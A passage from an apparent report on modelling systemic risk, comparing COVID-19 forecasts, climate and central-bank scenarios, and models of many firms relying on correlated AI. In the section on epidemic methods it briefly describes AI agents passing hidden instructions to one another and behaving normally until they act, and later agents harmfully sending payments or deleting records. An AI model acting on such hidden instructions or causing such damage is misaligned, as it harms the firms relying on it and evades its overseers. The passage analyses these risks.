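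Death counts are just as ambiguous. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, so a hundred deaths could mean anywhere from about 7,000 to 25,000 infections. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. If infections double every four days instead of every five, there are eight times as many after two months. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate the turning point of a growing epidemic with certainty in advance, and that modellers can confidently give only the probabilities of different outcomes.

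### Report 9

The Imperial College team published its projections on 16 March 2020. In its agent-based model, simulated people lived in households, went to schools and workplaces, and met others at random in the community. Roughly a third of infections occurred in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. The team set R<sub>0</sub> at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

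Ferguson and colleagues projected that if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. (The three equations above would give 88 per cent, and the clustering of contacts probably explains most of the gap.) They called this case unlikely and also modelled three months in which people with symptoms isolated, their households went into quarantine and the over-70s kept their distance. This halved deaths in the model, but patients needing intensive care still outnumbered the available beds by at least eight to one. Only measures that brought R to about 1 or below kept hospitals from being overwhelmed, and these would have to stay in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

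The projections of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States assumed no response to the epidemic, which never happened, so nobody can check them. More than a million Americans have died of COVID-19, but that was over several years, with lockdowns, vaccines and new variants, so the total doesn't test the projection. The projections for strict measures are easier to compare with events, and they were too low. For R<sub>0</sub> = 2.4, they ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on the measures and how early the government imposed them. The actual toll passed 100,000 within a year, though the government did not follow any of the modelled policies exactly.

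### Did forecasting fail?

Three months later, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) argued that epidemic models had badly misled governments. New York had prepared to need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds. On 10 April 2020, as numbers in intensive care began to fall, the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care. A Massachusetts General Hospital model indicated that even a gradual reopening of Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month, but the state recorded 896. Modellers had also overestimated deaths from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, giving a range of 3,100 to 65,000 for the UK, where 457 people died.

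Ioannidis and colleagues blamed the forecasts' failures partly on inflated early estimates of the death rate, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, and the way small errors grow in exponential models. They also objected that the models covered only COVID-19 and left out harm from the response, such as heart attack patients avoiding hospitals.

Their own forecasts did no better. The blog post *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) pointed out that in April Ioannidis had estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, and a version of the paper from later in June admits the mistake. The paper also listed as doubtful a warning by Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September, which they did.

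The main reply to the charge is that Report 9 contained projections, and a projection that leads people to act cannot be scored as if it were a forecast. Kucharski, in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, compares a decision-maker to a poker player with a difficult hand, who wants to know what would follow from calling or folding, not a guess about which they will choose. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, showed how a forecast can alter the epidemic it predicts. They added to the three equations above a rule that people reduce their contacts in response to the forecast peak. With their example settings, the peak was about 12 per cent lower than with no response, compared with about 8 per cent lower when people reacted only to current infections. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further if people reacted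 fast enough, and forecasts that were too low raised it. These percentages depend on an invented rule for behaviour, but the direction is plausible. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, in *How Pandemic Models Perform*, argue that this kind of influence makes a model worse at predicting but can count as a success if it changes the epidemic for the better.

Ioannidis and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it. They thought it would be a "nightmare" if scientists insisted lockdowns explained the whole gap between predictions and outcomes, because some measures might have done little good or even caused harm.

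The reply is convincing for the 510,000 and the 2.2 million, because Ferguson and colleagues plainly stated the assumptions behind those figures. It is less convincing for Georgia, which did reopen, although many residents may have stayed cautious. And if modellers can blame every miss on a change in behaviour, no outcome can count against a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring forecasts that had to allow for changes in behaviour, or by scoring projections only where their assumptions turned out to be roughly true. Two American projects allowed researchers to do both.

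### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which have to allow for whatever governments and the public might do. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Each forecast gave ranges as well as a central figure. The score penalised ranges that missed the outcome, and it also penalised wide ranges so that teams could not do well by being vague.

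The baseline was a simple model that predicted next week's deaths would equal this week's. Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline. The best was an ensemble, which the hub built by combining the forecasts of all the eligible models. Its error was 39 per cent lower than the baseline's. It seldom gave the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure 90 per cent of the time, while those of three individual models did so less than 50 per cent of the time.

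Combining models helps because their errors partly cancel. If one model forecasts 130 deaths, another forecasts 80 and the true number is 100, their average of 105 is closer than either. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. The COVID-19 models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble had the same bias, so an ensemble helps least at turning points, when hospitals most need a warning.

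Errors also grew the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had around 76 per cent more error than those one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance of a new wave.

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, because deaths follow infections by some weeks, which gives modellers advance notice. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts and found that ensembles again did best, but in the growth phases of three large waves the forecasters' 95 per cent ranges contained the true number less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that around two thirds of the case models were no more accurate than assuming cases would stay the same, and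 that ensembles had no advantage. That study measured only the percentage error of the central figure and not how well the models estimated their uncertainty, which may explain part of the disagreement about ensembles. Both studies give reason to doubt case forecasts made during a surge.

### Projections months ahead

The second project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began in December 2020 and projected what would happen over the next three to twelve months under stated assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which the organisers built by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertainties. For example, they might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four scenarios.

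*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) first checked the scenarios' assumptions against what happened. Data were available for 19 of the 28 uncertainties in the 14 public rounds, and in 14 of those 19 the true value fell between the high and low assumptions. But in half of the public rounds, a variant that the organisers had not anticipated took over and made the scenarios obsolete after an average of 22 weeks. Omicron's arrival made another round obsolete before the hub could publish it.

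Howerton and colleagues then scored the projections only for the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions had stayed closest to reality, 31 per cent of the total. In these, the ensemble's error for deaths was 58 per cent lower than that of a model that assumed no change. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true number of deaths 78 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a typical single model. But its error was about twice that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used more recent data. It also projected an increase in only 24 per cent of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising.

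The ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the 2021 Delta wave, even though scenarios set before the wave had assumed a range for how easily Delta would spread that proved correct. Vaccine protection faded faster than the teams expected, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, the projections were accurate for three months, helped by early data from South Africa. The projections were also useful for comparing policies, and two rounds informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for most age groups.

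The hub's method of combining models also suits problems where experts disagree. If one model projects about 1,000 deaths and another about 3,000, each with a fairly narrow range, averaging them point by point gives a narrow range around 2,000, which neither team expects. The hub instead averaged the probabilities after trimming the extremes, a method known as a linear opinion pool. This gives an even chance of roughly 1,000 or roughly 3,000 deaths, so planners can still see the disagreement.

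Together, the two evaluations show that the criticism by Ioannidis and colleagues was too sweeping. Combined forecasts of deaths were useful for about a month, and combined projections were useful for somewhat longer if no new variant arrived. But Ioannidis and colleagues were right to distrust single models that projected a whole season ahead, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict when a wave will start.

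### What has to be true for the method to work

Epidemiologists need to count cases, which was difficult for COVID-19 even with a good test for the virus. Ferguson and colleagues worked from estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of infections went unidentified. An AI agent that has picked up a hidden instruction from another agent may behave normally until the instruction takes effect, and no standard test exists to detect such an agent. Without a count of affected agents, an analyst could not estimate the growth rate, let alone *β* and *γ* separately.

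Transmission also has to stay roughly stable for as long as the projection runs. Governments often disrupt this by changing the rules, and *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that such changes made forecasts less accurate. In Report 9, one infection led to the next after 6.5 days on average, so the 22 weeks for which a typical scenario remained valid covered about 24 rounds of infection. AI agents that exchange messages every minute would complete 24 rounds in less than half an hour. The agents would hardly change in that time, which would help the model's accuracy, but people could not collect the data, fit the model and act on the result before the outbreak was over.

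Finally, attackers deliberately adapt to safeguards and viruses do not, so researchers who apply epidemic equations to AI agents cannot treat the transmission rate as a fixed property of the system. Variants invalidated many of the hub's scenarios, but they arose through mutation and selection, not in response to the projections.

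## Climate scenarios: how they are built and how central banks have used them

The COVID-19 scenarios that new variants made obsolete had lasted 22 weeks on average. Climate scenarios run to 2100 because people use them for decisions with long-term consequences, such as how high to build a sea wall. Researchers can look that far ahead because they understand the physics of warming well, but they understand its economic effects much less well. Central banks need to understand both to estimate how much banks could lose.

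### From a storyline to a bank's losses

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the latest phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate-modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results. In the Medium scenario, governments keep their current climate policies and add no new ones.

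The scenario starts as a storyline in which population, economic growth and technology follow a middle course and climate policy stays as it was in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues count only policies that governments have put into effect, not pledges. Both that choice and the assumption that today's policies continue after their announced end dates are judgements. Storylines can also have surprising gaps. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) notes that the previous set contained no wars.

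Next, an energy-economy model works out which fuels, technologies and land uses would meet demand in such a world, and calculates the resulting emissions. The results depend heavily on assumed costs, such as the price of solar panels. Several teams model the same storyline, and the organisers choose one result for all the climate centres to use. The models leave out any economic damage from warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for this because other researchers add the damage later and would otherwise count it twice. They concede that the scenarios are therefore plausible only if climate change does no damage, an assumption that matters most for the hottest scenarios.

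Modelers then feed the emissions into climate models, which differ in their climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) reports a range of 1.8 to 5.6°C in the previous phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which uses a fast approximation of such models, projects 1.5 to 4.0°C of warming by the last two decades of the century across scenarios based on current policies and national pledges.

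A damage function converts these changes in climate into lost economic output. Economists usually estimate it from past data, for example by measuring how much growth slowed in unusually hot years. But the historical record covers only about 1°C of variation, and estimates of the damage at 3°C can differ fourteen-fold, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*.

The last step is to estimate banks' losses. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) includes a scenario called No Additional Action. The Bank started from a current-policies scenario by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, and made it harsher. Warming reaches 3.3°C within 30 years, a level the Bank would otherwise expect only later in the century, and British share prices end up almost 20 per cent lower than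 they would have been. Seven banks and building societies estimated the effect on their borrowers and projected loan losses just over 50 per cent above normal.

Errors can grow along this chain. Suppose the percentage of output lost equals the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. Warming of 2°C then reduces output by 4 per cent and warming of 4°C reduces it by 16 per cent, so a twofold range for warming becomes a fourfold range for the loss. If the damage function could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the loss could be anywhere from 2 to 32 per cent, before any bank has estimated how many of its borrowers would default.

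The errors rarely all point the same way, however. If three links are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of 2<sup>√3</sup>, or about 3.3, rather than the 8 that would result if all three pointed the same way. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel like this. If every link assumes that past relationships will continue, for instance, they may fail together.

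### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

This chain does not give the probability that governments will keep their current policies. The IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

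The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out the arguments for and against having experts assign probabilities to climate scenarios. Supporters argue that decision-makers will otherwise make up their own, without the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases. Something like this happened when climate modellers who needed probabilities treated all 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. Opponents argue that climate change involves deep uncertainty, so probabilities obtained by questioning experts may misrepresent how little anyone knows. Lempert and colleagues (2004) accept that such estimates help to show which uncertainties matter most, but add that decision-makers may have good reason to expect the 21st century to differ from the 20th in ways that past trends would not reveal.

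The dispute came back over RCP8.5, for years the highest standard emissions path, and its successor SSP5-8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2075. Because no path carried a probability, readers could easily mistake the highest one for the expected one. In 2021 the IPCC wrote in passing that the likelihood of such scenarios "is considered low", as *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) recounts. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) reached a similar result by running a simple model many times, and only a small fraction of the runs exceeded the total emissions in SSP5-8.5.

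Van Vuuren and colleagues have now dropped SSP5-8.5 because they consider its emissions implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, government climate policies and lower recent emissions. In their new High scenario, governments abandon these policies and countries return to fossil fuels, but the heating effect still stays below that of SSP5-8.5. The top of the projected range for late-century warming falls from 6.1°C in the old scenarios to 4.2°C in the new ones, according to *GCMagicc v1*. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout.

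The new set still has no probabilities because, van Vuuren and colleagues explain, calculating them takes subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Dropping a path because it is too unlikely is a coarse probability judgement, so the new set is closer to what Schneider's side wanted than the official position suggests.

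Whether to ignore an extreme path also depends on the decision being made. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, contrasts people who adapt to climate change with people who decide how far to limit it. A harbour engineer cannot influence world emissions, and may reasonably ignore a path that governments would probably become alarmed by and abandon. A government deciding whether to cut emissions cannot ignore the path for that reason, because it would be assuming strict policies in order to conclude that they are unnecessary.

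RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast, so its end does not mean that a prediction failed. It became implausible partly because of climate policy. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports that President Trump took its end as an admission that the United Nations' projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A rough statement of likelihood from the start would have made this mistake harder to make.

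### The British and American exercises

Central banks worry about two kinds of climate risk. Physical risk comes from floods, storms, heat and other effects of warming. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels, which could, for example, leave an oil company unable to repay its loans. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), founded in 2017, now has 147 member central banks and supervisors. It publishes scenarios that cover both kinds of risk and include economic variables such as output and interest rates.

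The Bank of England used three scenarios, each lasting 30 years. In Early Action, the carbon price, which stands for all policies that make emissions costly, rises steadily from about $30 a tonne to almost $900 in 2050. In Late Action, it stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to over $1,000, which causes a recession and raises British unemployment to 8.5 per cent. In No Additional Action, warming reaches 3.3°C.

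Late Action was the worst scenario for the banks. They projected that loan losses would more than double from their normal level, an increase of about £110 billion, with about 40 per cent of these losses in the first five years of the transition. No Additional Action raised projected loan losses by only about half. This comparison understates the cost of doing nothing, because the exercise ends after 30 years, when the damage from warming is still growing, and leaves out conflict and migration. Insurers, who must pay for floods and storms, fared worst under No Additional Action even within the 30 years.

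The projected losses would reduce the firms' annual profits by 10 to 15 per cent on average. But the estimates varied so much that this average is a weak guide. When several firms assessed the same corporate customer, the highest estimate of losses was around ten times the lowest. Bank of England staff calculated that British insurance losses could be up to four times the figures insurers had submitted.

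The firms' planned responses were more informative. Insurers would raise prices in areas at risk, and about 7 per cent of the households they covered could end up without insurance. Banks would then lend less against those households' homes. Banks also planned to lend less to fossil fuel producers in all three scenarios, which could cause energy shortages if renewable supply did not grow fast enough. As in the ECB's later reverse stress test, the supervisor could look at all the plans together and see a danger that no firm could see from its own plan.

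The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise with six of the largest American banks. For physical risk, each bank estimated how a hurricane in the Northeast, and then a second disaster of its choice, would affect its property loans. The table shows the harshest version, in which nobody has insurance and losses are large enough to have only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year.

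| Average rise in the probability of default | Commercial property | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane in the Northeast | 0.4 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| Disaster chosen by each bank | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

A rise of 2.6 percentage points means 26 more defaults per thousand loans. The rarity of the disaster generally mattered more than the choice of emissions path, because physical risks differ clearly between paths only after 2050. The debate over RCP8.5 therefore matters less to a bank making ten-year loans than to a city planning its coast.

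For transition risk, the banks compared current policies with a path to net zero emissions by 2050. Over ten years, the average probability of default was higher on the net zero path, by about 0.3 percentage points for corporate loans and 1 point for commercial property. Again, banks that lent to the same companies disagreed. Their estimates of the effect differed by over 1 percentage point for more than a fifth of these loans, and by over 5 points for almost 6 per cent.

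Most of the banks considered these two scenarios too orderly to count as stress. Most also used their existing credit models and changed only the inputs, which assumes that borrowers will respond to a changed climate and economy as they did to past conditions.

### A damage estimate that many banks shared

Critics say that the NGFS scenarios understate losses. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* argues that the smooth, gradual growth of damage in the scenarios is hard to reconcile with climate scientists' view that 3°C of warming would be catastrophic. The scenarios leave out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, as when an ice sheet collapses. NGFS (2025) acknowledges this gap and says that its damage estimates also omit sea-level rise.

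These omissions make the estimates too low, but the NGFS also leaves out future adaptation, and that omission would make them too high. Pielke, in *Too Big to Fail*, cites a test of 800 plausible damage functions whose results ranged from large economic gains to large losses. The critics are right that the scenarios omit some of the worst possibilities, but nobody can say with confidence how far off the estimates are.

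For the 2024 edition of its long-term scenarios, the NGFS tried to improve its estimates by adopting a damage function that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature* that April. Earlier functions mostly used average temperature. The new one also covered variations in temperature and rainfall, and it allowed a climate shock to hold back growth for some years, a compromise between assuming a brief setback and assuming a permanent one.

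In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. One traced much of the result to a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 contained errors. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of output in 2100 fell from 62 per cent to 23 per cent. The other argued that the paper understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated regions.

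Kotz and his two co-authors revised the analysis, and the NGFS told users that the effect on the results was limited. But Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the changes were too fundamental for a simple correction. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The three researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms, and they agreed to the retraction.

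The NGFS advised users to take the retraction into account and promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. It also noted that the results covering only transition risk did not depend on the paper. *A huge retraction, the usual playbook, and reason for optimism*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, called this response inadequate and argued that users should ignore all the damage estimates. That seems right for the estimates based on the paper, although a bank that ignores them still needs another way to assess physical risk. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* adds that doubt about the true damage does not remove the threat, and that even the 23 per cent loss would be enormous.

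The episode also shows that a shared model can expose all its users to the same errors. Central banks in many countries could consult the same scenarios, so errors in one country's data could affect all of them at once. If the NGFS had offered several damage functions side by side, users would at least have seen how much the results depended on which function was used.

Central banks reply that they ran these exercises mainly to build skills. The Federal Reserve designed its pilot to help banks and supervisors measure climate risk better, and the results had no consequences for capital. The Bank of England did want to measure the size of the risk, but it also wanted firms to manage it better, and it did not use the results to set capital requirements. On this view, a tenfold disagreement about the same borrower is useful because it shows the firms where their data and methods are poor.

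This is a fair defence of a first attempt. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise left out trading losses, but its staff now estimate that if investors suddenly repriced assets to reflect climate risk, prices could fall as much as in recent episodes of market stress (Bank of England, 2026). The defence is weaker once people use the figures in real decisions. People also learn less from practice when nobody can check the answers, and the American banks reported that they had little data to test their models against.

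### Choosing without agreed probabilities

One method for planning under deep uncertainty is robust decision making, which Lempert helped to develop. Analysts calculate how a proposed plan would perform in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan and compare it with the alternatives. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well across the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

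Suppose a coastal town is choosing between three sea walls. The table gives each wall's total cost, including flood damage, in millions of euros. A wall's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest wall in that future, and the last column shows each wall's largest regret.

| | Small sea-level rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
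| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Low wall that engineers can raise later | 20 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

The adaptable wall is never the cheapest, but it costs at most 10 million more than the cheapest. The town can see this without agreeing on any probabilities.

The method still requires some judgement, since somebody has to choose which futures to test. If the town rules out a large rise as implausible, the low wall becomes the best choice in every remaining case. People would then argue over whether to include the large rise, much as they have argued over RCP8.5.

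Analysts can, however, ask how likely a future must be to change the decision. If only the small and large rises are possible, the adaptable wall costs 10 million more than the low wall if the rise is small and saves 40 million if it is large. The adaptable wall is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of a large rise is above 20 per cent. Two experts who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent can agree to build it. This meets much of Schneider's demand for probabilities without requiring a precise figure.

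Another answer is the storyline approach, which is different from writing the social storylines at the start of the chain. Researchers take one event, often a real storm or drought, and trace its causes and consequences in detail. They might simulate a past storm again in air that is 2°C warmer. Such air can hold roughly 14 per cent more water vapour, so the storm could bring more rain, and engineers could then check whether the pumps would keep a particular hospital dry. Researchers use this approach to estimate what a particular storm would do if it came, not how often such storms occur.

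Some banks in the American pilot did something similar. They moved the paths of historical hurricanes over areas where they had many loans and added the sea levels expected in 2050. Modelling a specific storm can expose a weak point that an average would hide, such as a single road that all the repair crews depend on. But a detailed account can also make an event seem more likely than it is, and modelling one storm doesn't show how much to spend on protection against storms in general.

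### Known physics, few drivers and slow change

Climate scenarios work best where the physics is known. Carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of why it was emitted, and it mixes through the atmosphere, so its effect on global temperature depends far more on the total emitted than on which country emitted it. Many social storylines can lead to the same emissions, so researchers can combine a single climate simulation with all of them. A few quantities, mainly greenhouse gases, other pollutants and land use, provide most of the information about society that a climate model requires.

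The method also relies on its subject changing slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues held their first meeting for the new scenarios in June 2023 and planned to start the main climate simulations in spring 2026. The previous round ran from 2015 to 2020, and by its end several of the projected years had already passed. That delay was inconvenient for climate researchers, but an AI scenario that took five years to prepare would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

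These conditions hold much better for the step from emissions to warming than for the steps from warming to economic output and bank losses. In the later steps, firms' estimates for the same customers differed tenfold, and errors in one country's data more than doubled a global estimate. AI systemic risk resembles these later steps more closely because it depends on how people and institutions respond to trouble. Researchers also have no agreed measure for AI comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide for the climate.

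## Mathematical models of many firms relying on the same AI

Researchers have no record of system-wide AI failures to analyse, but they can model what would happen to a group of firms that relied on similar AI. The models make assumptions about how alike the firms' systems are, how trades move prices and how people react. Some conclusions hold for almost any values assumed, while others depend on specific values that nobody has checked.

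### Why adding firms stops helping

Suppose *n* firms each use AI to value the same loans. Their errors all have variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and any two firms' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is then *n* variances of σ<sup>2</sup> plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ<sup>2</sup>. Dividing by *n*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the average error:

σ<sup>2</sup> × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

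The first term shrinks as more firms join, but the second approaches *r*. The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of the average error as a share of the spread of one firm's error.

| Correlation *r* | Spread with 100 firms | Spread with unlimited firms | Independent firms that would do as well as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 2 |
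| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Firms may still have good reason to adopt the shared AI. If it halves each firm's error but raises the correlation between firms' errors from 0 to 0.5, the errors cancel out less, and the average error of 100 firms becomes about three and a half times as large. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even when it is better than the alternatives for each user.

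These results follow from arithmetic and don't establish how large *r* is. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) assumes that the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions rises with the overlap between their vendors, which is plausible but true by definition in the model rather than a finding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests for correlated AI errors on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site where the answers eventually become known. This is a better start toward estimating *r*, though errors about world events may be more or less correlated than errors about loans.

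Systemic risk can also be large when the correlation between firms' losses is low. Suppose each firm has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 1,000 million euros, and all firms share a 1 in 200 chance each year of an AI fault that costs each of them 100 million. The correlation between two firms' losses is only about 0.05. A single firm loses 150 million on average in its worst 1 per cent of years. As the number of firms grows, the independent losses average out to 1 million per firm, but the shared loss does not shrink, so the average loss per firm in the worst 1 per cent of years never falls below 51 million.

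Nagaraj and Lee prove the general version of this result. In their simulation, a single AI agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against recoverable losses. The reserve per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 used one shared model. Assuming a shared fault implies that the reserve per agent has a floor, but the floor's height depends on numbers that Nagaraj and Lee say they chose for illustration.

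### A multiplier for market losses

When firms trade on their estimates, a shared error can also move prices and reinforce itself. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market for one risky asset in which a share φ of investors use AI. Each AI system's error has a part common to all the systems and a part unique to that system, and ρ sets the weight of the common part. Human investors make independent errors.

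The model combines three mechanisms. The first is herding, because the common error leads many investors to buy or sell together. The second is that predictions change what they predict. If AI systems undervalue a company and sell its shares, the lower price can make borrowing more expensive and reduce the company's actual value. In Meng and Chen's model, β is the fraction of the gap between price and value that passes into value each period. With β at 0.28, a company worth 100 whose price falls to 90 is worth 97.2 a period later, so the AI's low valuation appears partly correct.

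The third mechanism is human dependence. People who rely on AI lose skill, which makes their own judgement a worse alternative to the AI. Fund managers also risk their jobs if they depart from the consensus and do badly.

Meng and Chen combine the first two mechanisms in one number, here called *k*:

*k* = φρβ/λ′

where λ′ measures how far a trade moves the price. A loss of 1 leads to a further loss of *k*, then *k*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). They estimate that *k* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so that feedback makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. If *k* were 0.7, losses would more than triple.

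Even the low end could change the result of a stress test. The hypothetical bank tested earlier lost 9 billion euros and kept 6 billion in capital, above the minimum of 4.5 billion. If all its losses came from market prices and feedback raised them by 18 per cent, it would keep only 4.4 billion and fail the test.

Several of the paper's theorems follow almost directly from its definitions. If predictions do not alter values, β is zero, so *k* is zero and nothing amplifies losses, no matter how closely investors herd. If people do not lose skill, the market can leave the all-AI state as easily as it entered. Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with feedback produces a multiplier of this form, and that heavy borrowing can amplify losses in other ways.

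Their claim that *k* grows faster than adoption is weaker. In their equations, λ′ falls as more investors use AI, which pushes *k* up. They describe this fall as a loss of market depth, but λ′ is the effect of a trade on the price, so a lower value means a deeper market, which should dampen the feedback.

Meng and Chen examined one part of this process with real data, using 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2013 and 2024. On a scale where 0 means no holdings in common and 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity among the larger managers rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The rise is small and may have causes other than AI, although Meng and Chen tried to rule out several. Quarterly holdings data also cannot show investors rushing to sell within an hour.

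The three inputs to the multiplier are less secure:

- They infer an adoption rate φ of 0.70 from the convergence of portfolios, not from a count of AI users. In their own simulation, adoption started at 10 per cent and settled at about 40.
- They estimate ρ at 0.60 from how closely the returns of AI-using managers move together. If the common and separate parts of the error are equally noisy, this means a correlation between two firms' errors of ρ<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36.
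- They estimate β at 0.28 from how long gaps between price and value persist, and concede that investors who were simply learning would leave the same pattern.

The range of 18 to 54 per cent is therefore a calibration that nobody has checked against an actual AI-driven crash. The paper's figures for price moves within a day also come from the model.

### An index of uniformity and a stress test

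Meng and Chen propose that regulators track an AI Monoculture Index, equal to φρβ, which they estimate at about 0.12. They say the index maps directly to the multiplier, but it leaves out λ′. The same 0.12 gives a *k* of 0.15 if λ′ is 0.78 and a *k* of 0.35 if λ′ is 0.34, so a regulator could not judge the size of the danger from the index alone. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists two alternatives, a qualitative index and one based on errors in credit decisions, and adds its own measure for AI systems that advise private investors.

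The stress test that Meng and Chen derive from the model is more promising. A supervisor would assume an extreme error in the signal that AI systems share, measure how similar the firms' models are, and add the second-round effects of their trades. Firms whose models were highly correlated would have to hold more capital. A supervisor could do much of this without agreed values for β or λ′. For example, it could give every bank's model the same false price data and record how many issued sell orders.

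Meng and Chen also simulated some remedies. Limiting how far investors could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26 per cent, while limiting the correlation between models helped only modestly. Slowing trading made matters worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. These results depend on the same calibration, but researchers could test the result on slower trading by comparing countries with different limits on trading speed.

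### Treating an agent's mistake like a loan default

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt a formula from lending to cover the harm an AI agent can do by sending a payment or deleting a record, which a market model leaves out. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would not recover, and the amount outstanding. For an agent, these become the probability of at least one harmful action, the share of the damage that staff cannot detect and repair in time, and how much the agent's permissions allow it to damage.

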